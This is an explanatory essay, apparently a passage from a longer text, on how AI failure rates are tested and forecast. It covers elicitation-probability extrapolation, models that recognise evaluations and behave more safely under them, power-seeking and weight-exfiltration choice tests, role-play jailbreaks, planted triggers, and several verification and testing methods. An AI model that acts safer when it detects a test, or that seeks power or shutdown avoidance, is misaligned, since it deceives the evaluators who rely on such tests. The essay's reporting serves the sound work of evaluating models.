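An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the share was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. So most forecasts were useful and some were badly wrong, and a tester cannot tell in advance which are which. The average error was below 0.02 in absolute terms because the probabilities were mostly tiny.

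For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it makes the model seem safer than it is. The straight-line forecasts were too low in about a third of cases, and the bell-curve forecasts in nearly three quarters.

Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of prompts would have an elicitation probability above some level, such as 0.5, from test sets in which no prompt reached it. Here they used the probability of a key word in the harmful answer, which is higher than that of the whole answer. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, compared with more than 3 orders of magnitude for the bell curve. With 1,000 passes, the zero-failure bound would establish only that the share is below about 0.3%. The fitted line gives an estimate from the same prompts, but its accuracy depends on the assumption about the top end of the distribution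 of elicitation probabilities, whereas the bound holds for any distribution.

A third forecast concerned the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts runs once:

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The probability that at least one prompt elicits a behaviour can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to do so. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001, it is 63%. Forecasts of this probability from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for forecasts based on a bell curve.

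A model can word the same answer in many ways, so checking for one exact sentence misses other answers that give the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. They left out questions for which some prompt in a sample of 100 produced the key word at least half the time. The forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the prompt most likely to produce the key word would do so more than half the time. Many but not all of the distributions were roughly straight at the top when plotted.

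They also tried prompts that nobody had designed to cause harm. They generated 100,000 sets of developer instructions, such as instructions to act as a sales or health assistant, and gave the model questions with two possible actions. One action would gain the model power, keep it from going offline, or move its weights or important information elsewhere. The method's forecast of the highest probability of choosing that action was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no test prompt had made the model more likely than not to choose that action, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a tester most needs a forecast. A choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts freely.

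The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked it over that range. In a separate experiment on choosing a model to generate attacks, Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extended. A planted trigger would make the forecasts too low, because the ten highest scores among ordinary prompts would not reflect it.

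### When real prompts differ from test prompts

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption because the researchers split one large set of prompts into two parts. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

The effect can be large. Suppose the riskiest kinds of prompt are ten times as common in real use as in the test. The top 1 in 100,000 real prompts then corresponds to the top 1 in a million test prompts, and the forecast in the example should have been 0.065 instead of 0.017. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or from a small trial release. This helps more with ordinary users than with attackers, who adjust their prompts to the model's answers, but ordinary users' habits also change as they learn what a model can do.

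If a model can distinguish tests from real use, it may respond differently to two prompts that make the same request in similar words, because one looks like a test and the other looks like real use.

### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models several questions about where each transcript came from, and scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

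The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models tested from each of three companies, the newest did best.

The models also often mistook real use for tests. In a side experiment, six models judged transcripts of real use that the same six models had produced. All six judged the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, but even for these, 41% to 60% of the answers pointed to a test, depending on the judges' developer. Which model had produced a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, so what looks like recognising a test may partly be recognising a writing style. Li and colleagues propose a statistical correction for this.

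A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves, provided that the models answer honestly. A model's unprompted comments are also a poor guide to what it notices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. However, the rate at which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. A tester who only read the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six open-weight models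 and found that all of them represent tests and real use differently in at least some layers.

None of this matters for a forecast unless the model also behaves differently. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave 17 open-weight models harmful requests combined with a role-play technique meant to get round their training. In one condition the prompt did not mention a test, and in another it described the test in full. These are the shares of safe responses for six of the models:

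| Model | No mention of a test | Test described |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 40% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% |

These differences are large, but they would probably be smaller in a normal test. The description included how the researchers would score the answers and what might follow from the result, so it could have served as a hint about how to behave. When the prompt did not mention a test, 12% of QwQ-32B's responses mentioned that it might be one, compared with 9% or less for every other model.

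Noticing a test did not always change the outcome either. In a third condition, the prompt gave background on safety testing and encouraged the model to consider its situation. DeepSeek-R1 then mentioned being tested in 55% of cases, but only 2% of its responses were safe. QwQ-32B mentioned it in 48% of cases, and its share of safe responses rose from 9% to 43%.

Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give stronger evidence of cause and effect. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered this awareness in reasoning models and found that safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed reasoning about tests and found that the rate of covert actions changed. Tests may therefore make some models look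 safer than they are. Li and colleagues point out that other models might look less safe if they treat a simulation as having no real consequences.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety prompts, but recognises 80% of them as tests and never misbehaves on those. Then only the other 600 passes are evidence about real use, and the zero-failure bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A tester can't make this correction without knowing which prompts the model recognised. The straight-line forecast has the same weakness, because caution during a test would lower the ten highest scores.

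### Predicting from what a question demands

Researchers can use elicitation probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large set will be, but not to identify that prompt. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to predict success on individual questions. They rate each question by what it demands of the model, rather than grouping questions by wording or subject.

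They use 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth number is for how hard the answer is to guess, since it is easier to guess on a multiple-choice question than on an open one. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings agreed with those of five people at 0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement.

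A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical school mathematics problem from GSM8K has a demand of 2 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning, and the model gets 90.5% of GSM8K right. On the hard version of OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, typical demands are around 4 or 5, and the model gets 13.3% right. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but a tester who put them in one class and used the score on one to predict the score on the other would have been far off.

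For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a predictor that used only the 19 numbers for a question to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They measured each predictor by AUROC, which here is the probability that a question the model got right receives a higher estimate than one it got wrong. A tester who knows only the model's average accuracy must give every question the same estimate, which scores 0.5.

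The predictor averaged 0.84 on new questions from tasks in its training data, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The average gap between predicted and actual success was 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) and slightly worse on new ones (0.79), but fell much further behind on new benchmarks. This suggests that it had partly learned what questions from each benchmark look like, which doesn't help with a new benchmark.

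Even with rated demands, prediction was weaker on new benchmarks, where testers most need it. In the 2025 preprint of the study, the drop was largest for reasoning models, at between 0.05 and 0.11. The researchers suggest this is because their 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and contain too few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, so the shortage of hard questions has probably become worse since.

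Questions with the same ratings form an equivalence class, and the predictor has to give them all the same estimate. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these demands to choose a small subset of benchmark questions to test. But two paraphrases of a question will usually have the same ratings, so a predictor based on ratings can't foresee when a model will get one right and the other wrong. The scales also describe what a question requires, not whether a model should answer it. A harmful request can be easy to answer, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues leave scales for safety to later work.

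### What people conclude from one answer

Most users have neither elicitation probabilities nor rated demands, so they try a few questions and form an opinion. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form these opinions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples of this, with questions from 79 tasks.

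A participant whose estimate changes is treating the two questions as related, much as a tester puts two inputs in one class. For most randomly chosen pairs, estimates did not change. A small language model trained on the responses could predict which pairs would change people's minds with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. Its predictions also suggest that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones, with average predicted probabilities of 46% and 32%.

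These expectations can make a better model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic. Users of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal amounts of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, although it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

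To see whether this happens with real models, they scored how well people's beliefs matched the answers of eight models. Let b be a person's belief that the model will get a question right, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Each pair of questions earns

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

and the total is then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α sets how much mistakes matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

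GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% level, 0.569, and the worst at the 99% level, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for the ranking at the 99% level is thin, because the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, the score of the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs and the trained model's estimates of people's beliefs. At that level the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means that people would still have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. People would have been too confident about all eight models, which is a more striking result than the ranking.

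Some cases are hard to attribute to user carelessness. Llama 2 70B worked out where one player in a football team ended up after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about another player. It also answered a question about economic quantities correctly but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. In each case, participants who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. Vafa and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how common it is.

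### Difficulty and prompting stability

People also expect a model that can solve hard problems to solve easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers rated the difficulty of every question from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people whom participants expected to fail it.

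Difficulty in this sense predicted the models' accuracy fairly well, with harder questions producing more errors. But the models also made errors on easy questions. On the easiest questions in each task, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, after an allowance for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The one clear exception to the errors on easy questions was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but it is still natural for users of any newer model to expect it to get easy questions right.

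The researchers ran each question in 15 natural wordings taken from sources such as textbooks and exams, or inspired by them. They measured prompting stability, which asks how likely a right answer is to stay right, and a wrong one to stay wrong, when another wording is drawn at random. As before, let pᵢ be the share of wordings of item i that the model gets right and p̄ its average accuracy. The two probabilities are

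(average of pᵢ²)/p̄ and (average of (1 − pᵢ)²)/(1 − p̄)

Prompting stability is the mean of the two probabilities, rescaled so that the lowest possible value becomes 0 and the highest 100. This simplifies to 100 × (1 − w), where w is the within-item share of the variance. In the earlier example with 16 mixed questions out of 100, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.80, so their mean is 0.875 and the stability is 75, which matches a within-item share of a quarter. Prompting stability therefore gives the same information as the measure in Brittlebench.

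Models trained to follow instructions were more stable than the raw models they came from, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues still found "pockets of variability" at every level of difficulty. Some wordings gave fewer errors on hard questions and more on easy ones, so someone who picks a prompt because it works well on hard questions may get worse results on easy ones. As in Brittlebench, each wording was run only once, so some of the instability may come from chance.

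### Do people's classes match the model's?

Human ideas such as difficulty and logical reasoning clearly carry some information about where a model will fail, since both the difficulty scores and the 18 rated demands helped predict it. But the predictor built on rated demands had an advantage that users lack, because it combined 19 ratings and had learned from thousands of the same model's results how much each one mattered. A person who has seen one answer has to guess, probably from experience with other people. For example, a person who can track one football player through a series of swaps can nearly always track another.

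The mismatch would matter less if people caught the errors afterwards. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this by asking participants to judge whether models' answers were right. Participants often accepted wrong answers, including on questions they recognised as difficult. They did so rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking an answer takes little effort.

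## Attempts to build classes that hold

Classes based on human judgement often contain both inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Some researchers have responded by defining the classes differently. Others have changed what the tester checks, or trained the network to behave more uniformly within the existing classes.

### Splitting a class when it fails

Engineers who test driving software often sort road scenes by categories such as weather and time of day. In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) provisionally treat each combination of categories as an equivalence class. Experts propose the categories, and the tester believes in a class as long as all its tests give the same result. When a new test gives a different result, the tester either corrects the network or refines the categories.

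A tester might divide the inputs to a network that detects vehicles ahead into two categories, time (day or night) and vehicle (present or absent), which make four classes. The network passes one test photograph from each class, all taken in clear weather and none showing a white vehicle. Then it misses a white lorry on a snowy day. If the engineers can't correct the network, the tester splits "present" into "white vehicle" and "other vehicle" and adds a category for snow. This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 classes, and the five photographs cover only five of them.

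Cheng and Yan point out that a real system can easily have 50 categories. With two options each, that makes 2⁵⁰ classes, or about 10¹⁵. They therefore settle for combinatorial testing, which only requires the tests to cover every combination of options within every group of γ categories. With γ = 2, the driving example has 16 pairs of options to cover. The five photographs cover 11, and three more cover the rest: a white vehicle on a clear night, an empty road on a snowy night, and a vehicle of another colour in snow.

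In general, if there are m categories with at most S options each, full coverage takes at most C(m, γ) × S^γ tests, where C(m, γ) is the number of ways to choose γ categories from m. Cheng and Yan show that one refinement adds at most

C(m, γ−1) × S^γ

further tests. For 50 categories with two options each and γ = 2, these limits are 4,900 and 200. A refinement adds relatively few tests because every missing combination includes the new option, which leaves only γ − 1 other categories to choose. (The same argument would justify S^(γ−1), so 100 tests would be enough.)

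Full coverage in this sense still assumes that each class is homogeneous. A single test cannot reveal an inconsistency within a class, so for a class with only one test, the tester's belief that it is homogeneous rests on expert judgement alone. Refinement can also achieve nothing. Cheng and Yan prove that a tester can always restore consistency by adding a category that separates the new input from all earlier ones, which resembles Hamlet and Taylor's target painted around the arrow. To avoid classes with a single member, they try to leave a margin around the new input in which the network gives the same result. Calculating this margin exactly is too slow for large networks, so their program checks only a few directions, towards the nearest earlier tests.

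Cheng and Yan tried the program on a network that keeps a car in its lane. The network reads six numbers, such as the car's sideways velocity. The program refined the classes until all the tests in a class had the same steering result, one of five from strong left to strong right. After 80,000 tests, it had divided the six inputs into 41, 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals. The total had risen only from 106 to 115 over the last 40,000 tests because, they explain, most new tests agreed with earlier ones.

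However, those intervals define about 11.7 million classes, and 80,000 tests can cover at most 0.7% of them. The first test in a class cannot conflict with an earlier one, so the slowdown is weak evidence that the classes are homogeneous.

### Coverage of a network's units

A tester can look inside the network instead of relying on experts. Grouping inputs by the full on/off pattern of the units gives far too many linear regions to test, so researchers have proposed coarser measures. The best known is neuron coverage, which is modeled on code coverage. It is the share of units whose output, scaled between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. If a test puts four of a network's six units above 0 and one above 0.75, coverage is 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75.

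High coverage can be easy to reach. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that 100 ordinary photographs covered 95% of the units in a ResNet at t = 0 (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020). Coverage also doesn't measure which units turn on together. If each of 96 units can be turned on, at most 96 tests are enough to turn each one on once, but those units may have up to 2⁹⁶ on-off patterns.

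To find out whether higher coverage makes better tests, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two methods for generating adversarial examples. Besides looking for errors, the modified methods tried to spread activity more evenly across the network's units. The researchers generated 2,095 sets of 100 test images for eight networks, which read digits, labelled photographs or predicted steering angles. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three desirable properties:

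| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause an error | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural appearance | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance among the predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test set. For finding errors, though, the evidence points more towards no consistent relationship than towards harm. Across eight combinations of two attacks and four thresholds, the correlation between coverage and errors found, averaged over the networks, was between −0.08 and 0.10 in all but one.

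The design may also have caused some of the negative correlations, because a search with two goals often does worse at each. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time when they ignored coverage and 35% when coverage had the greatest weight. So the experiment is good evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests. It is weaker evidence about a varied set of ordinary images that happens to have high coverage.

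### Clusters of similar inputs

*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) groups inputs by their own features, without using the network under test. It compresses each input into a short list of numbers and clusters similar lists. Different compression and clustering methods give different maps of the inputs, so *TOPOMAP* trains a separate neural network to tell pairs of clusters apart. It keeps the map whose clusters this network distinguishes best, on the assumption that a person could distinguish them too.

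To test the map, De Vita and colleagues used networks with planted training faults. A set of inputs counts as exposing a fault if the faulty network misbehaves on it. Selecting 9% of the inputs with the map exposed a fault with 100% probability, compared with 65% for a random selection of the same size.

That is a large gain, but a tester may find it hard to reproduce. De Vita and colleagues combined clusters according to whether they exposed the planted faults, whereas a tester looking for an unknown fault doesn't know which clusters to combine. Natural faults may also be less concentrated than planted ones.

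The map can help a tester find areas with unusually high failure rates even if its clusters are not homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor's simulations suggested that partitioning is useful in such areas. But if one input in a cluster passes, the others may still fail, just as two questions with the same rated demands may have different results.

### Cells too small to contain two labels

A class can be so small that all its members must have the same right answer. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how small it needs to be for images. They took the distance between two images to be the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the closest training images with different labels:

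| Images | Usual limit in attacks | Closest pair with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet labels) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for house numbers and ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, the distance between the closest pair is more than twice the usual attack limit.

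Yang and colleagues proved that if images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can make no errors and keep its answer under any change smaller than r. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest real image. If someone changes a picture of a cat by less than r, the result is still more than r from every picture of a dog, because the original was at least 2r from all of them. The result is closer to the original cat, so the classifier still answers "cat".

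This classifier needs every image that could occur, but Yang and colleagues' measurements cover only the images in the datasets. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard fails on about a quarter of the test images. The separation guarantees that each small cell has one correct label, but a trained network can still mislabel part of the cell.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, therefore measure how often the network fails inside each cell. They combine the results with the formula used earlier for partition testing,

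θ = Σᵢ pᵢθᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that an input in real use falls in cell i, and θᵢ is the failure rate in that cell. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells narrower than the smallest distance between differently labelled examples.
2. Estimate each pᵢ by smoothing a sample of inputs that represents real use.
3. Give each cell the label of the examples in it. If it has none, use the label that the network itself gives most often there.
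4. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the network's errors to estimate θᵢ.
5. Multiply each θᵢ by pᵢ and add up the results.

In their main example, a network labels points in a square with sides of length 1. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they used 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. The cells' average failure rate was 0.30%, and weighting by pᵢ raised it to 0.49%, because most errors were near the middle of the square, where inputs were common.

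The network's error rate on ordinary test points was much higher, at 1.80%. If those points represent real use, as the method assumes, 1.80% is a direct estimate of the same failure rate, so 0.49% looks too low. Step 3 may be part of the reason, because if the network mislabels every point in a cell that contains no labelled example, the method treats the wrong label as correct and records a failure rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the network does better than guessing in every cell.

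Their statistical margin is also doubtful. They give an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. Their formula adds a multiple of the square root of the variance, but the published figure matches a calculation that uses the variance without taking its square root. Unless they mislabelled that column of results, the limit should be about 0.88%.

### Why the number of cells explodes

The square needed 62,500 cells because it has only two dimensions. The number of cells is the number of intervals per dimension raised to the power of the number of dimensions. Using Yang and colleagues' distances:

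- An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Cells narrower than 0.737 need at least two intervals per pixel, which makes 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.
- A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Cells narrower than 0.212 need at least five intervals per value, which makes 5³⁰⁷² cells, or about 10²¹⁴⁷.

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network to compress MNIST images to 8 numbers and CIFAR-10 images to 16, and divided this smaller space into cells. They tested only the most common cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. The estimated failure rates were 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. These estimates count errors on slightly altered images as well as on the originals, so they don't measure quite the same thing as test error. They also depend on the compression keeping images with different labels apart.

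Leaving rare cells untested limits how low a failure rate the method can support. Suppose the tested cells account for 99% of real use. If the tester cautiously assumes that the network always fails in the others, the estimated failure rate cannot fall below 1%, however well the network does in the tested cells. Assuming an average failure rate in the untested cells gives a lower estimate, but the tester knows least about those cells.

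Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method and applied it to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They argue that knowing what proportion of inputs cause errors is more useful than knowing whether any do, since networks are almost never free of errors and every application tolerates some risk. That is reasonable for an underwater vehicle, but less so where somebody may search for the errors, because they can be easy to find even when only a tiny proportion of inputs cause them.

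### Proving that a region is uniform

Formal verification aims to prove that a network gives the same label everywhere in a region. The small network described earlier has inputs x and y and first-layer totals of 4x + y, −2y and −x + y. Suppose its "cat" score is twice the first unit's output plus the third unit's, and its "dog" score is always 5. When the first and third units are on, the "cat" score equals 7x + 3y.

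Now let each input move by up to 0.1 from the point (0, 1), so that x lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and y between 0.9 and 1.1:

- 4x + y is at least 0.5, so the first unit is always on.
- −x + y is at least 0.8, so the third unit is always on.
- 7x + 3y is therefore at most 0.7 + 3.3 = 4.0.

The score for "cat" is always below 5 in this region, so the network classifies every input there as "dog". The proof covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require running the network on any of them.

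If the inputs can move by 0.25, 4x + y can be as low as −0.25, so the first unit may be on or off and the proof must cover both cases. With k undecided units, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases. Verification programs can rule out many of them together, but the work can still grow very quickly. Dong and colleagues name network size and the number of inputs as the main limits of exact methods.

Developers of these programs compete every year on standard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next competition again compared programs by scalability and speed. Prompts pose a further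 obstacle, because a proof about all rewordings of a question needs an exact definition of which sentences count as rewordings.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's units. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and answers with the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the majority label stays the same for any change to the image shorter than

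R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

If p_B has its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the earlier formula for the distance to a flat boundary, d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with μ = 1 − p_A. For an ordinary network that distance was only a prediction, because a thin spike in the boundary could bring an error much closer. The distance is guaranteed for the smoothed classifier because a thin spike hardly affects a majority vote over noisy copies.

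Moving the image by a distance δ moves all its noisy copies too, which in the worst case lowers p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ). This value stays above one half, and the label keeps its majority, as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about the network than these probabilities.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network answers "panda" for all 1,000 noisy copies. By the zero-failure bound, p_A is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies were labelled "panda", the radius would be about 0.95. For an image with 150,528 colour values, a radius of 0.62 allows every value to change by only 0.0016, less than half a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. More noise would increase the radius if p_A stayed the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same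 within the radius, so "panda" may still be wrong.

*CluCERT* (2025) applies the idea to text. It masks some words in a sentence, replaces them with similar ones, and takes a majority vote over many such versions. The resulting guarantee covers changes to a few words, but not a translation or a reordered sentence. It also depends on the replacements keeping the sentence's meaning.

### Statistical certificates for prompts

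Other recent methods put limits on a language model's failure rate, which is a weaker claim than uniformity. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), for example, calculates limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single given prompt. Its program explores possible continuations of an answer, starting with those most likely to be harmful, as judged from the model's internal state. The probabilities of the harmful answers it finds add up to a minimum for the total probability of a harmful answer. This can prove that a prompt has rare harmful answers that ordinary sampling would miss, but a low minimum does not prove that the prompt is safe.

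*Lumos* (2025) reports upper and lower limits on the probability that a model responds safely to harmful requests combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, texts meant to get round its safety training. For one request, the limits for Llama 3.2 3B were 4% and 95%. Averaged over ten requests, they were 39% and 90% for that model and 52% and 76% for a small Qwen 3 model. Intervals this wide may be enough to reject a model but are rarely enough to justify relying on one.

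*BEAVER* (2025) draws 300 prompts at random from a stated distribution, checks whether the model's risk exceeds a threshold on each, and calculates a bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. In a privacy test, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models, at 95% confidence. The result applies to untested prompts as long as they come from the same distribution.

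In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), the certificates for safety judges explicitly require the model's weights, its method of choosing tokens, its developer instructions and the distribution of prompts to stay the same between certification and use. The distribution may include attacks, but the certificates no longer apply once attackers adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

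### Testing relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing checks whether the outputs for related inputs fit together, so the tester does not need to know the right answer to either. This addresses what Hamlet and Taylor considered the main practical obstacle to large numbers of tests. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, give the example of a search engine, which should find more pages for "software" than for "software testing". They write such a relation as

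g(P(x)) = P(f(x))

where P is the program, f changes the input, and g describes how the output should change in response. For a meaning-preserving rewording, g leaves the output as it is. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of replacing a word with a synonym, which should not change whether a model classes a text as positive or negative.

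A relation can also require the output to change, and such tests can expose the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in image classifiers. A model that ignores the word "not" will pass every test that substitutes synonyms but fail one that adds "not" to reverse the meaning.

The method can easily produce many tests. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models using 36 relations. *LLMORPH* (2026), a public testing tool, implements 36 of the 191 relations its developers collected.

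If a sound relation fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. But relations are not always sound. Racharak and colleagues propose one in which adding negation should reverse the answer, and their example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon". The two negatives cancel out, so applying the relation strictly would count a consistent model as wrong.

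A metamorphic test, such as checking that a model gives the same answer to two wordings of a question, can fail by chance. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time in every wording, 18% of pairs of independent answers will disagree. A model can also pass with wrong answers, for example by naming Sydney as Australia's capital in every wording. Metamorphic tests therefore complement tests with known answers but cannot replace them.

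### Training models to answer alike

If a class mixes successes and failures, developers can also try to change the model. The simplest way is to train it on several wordings of each example. Sadrieh found that the gradients from different wordings, which give the direction and size of the adjustment to every weight, then partly cancel. For 57% of the weights in a small Llama model, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

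Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, removes some of this conflict. It ignores the smallest 20% of the adjustments for each wording. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three wordings adjust a weight by +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is about 0.33. The positive total is 5 and the negative total is 4, so Prompt-TIES averages only +3 and +2, which gives +2.5.

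Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with several human-written templates for each. The main measure was the variance in scores across templates, on examples that a model could solve with at least one template. Prompt-TIES and a similar method roughly halved this variance in the two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights. The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion weights. Those models were already more consistent, but Sadrieh also trained them differently, adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of size and training technique.

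More consistent answers are not necessarily better. Sadrieh examined six examples on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them. For one of those four, the answer was wrong, so its prompts formed a homogeneous class in which every input failed.

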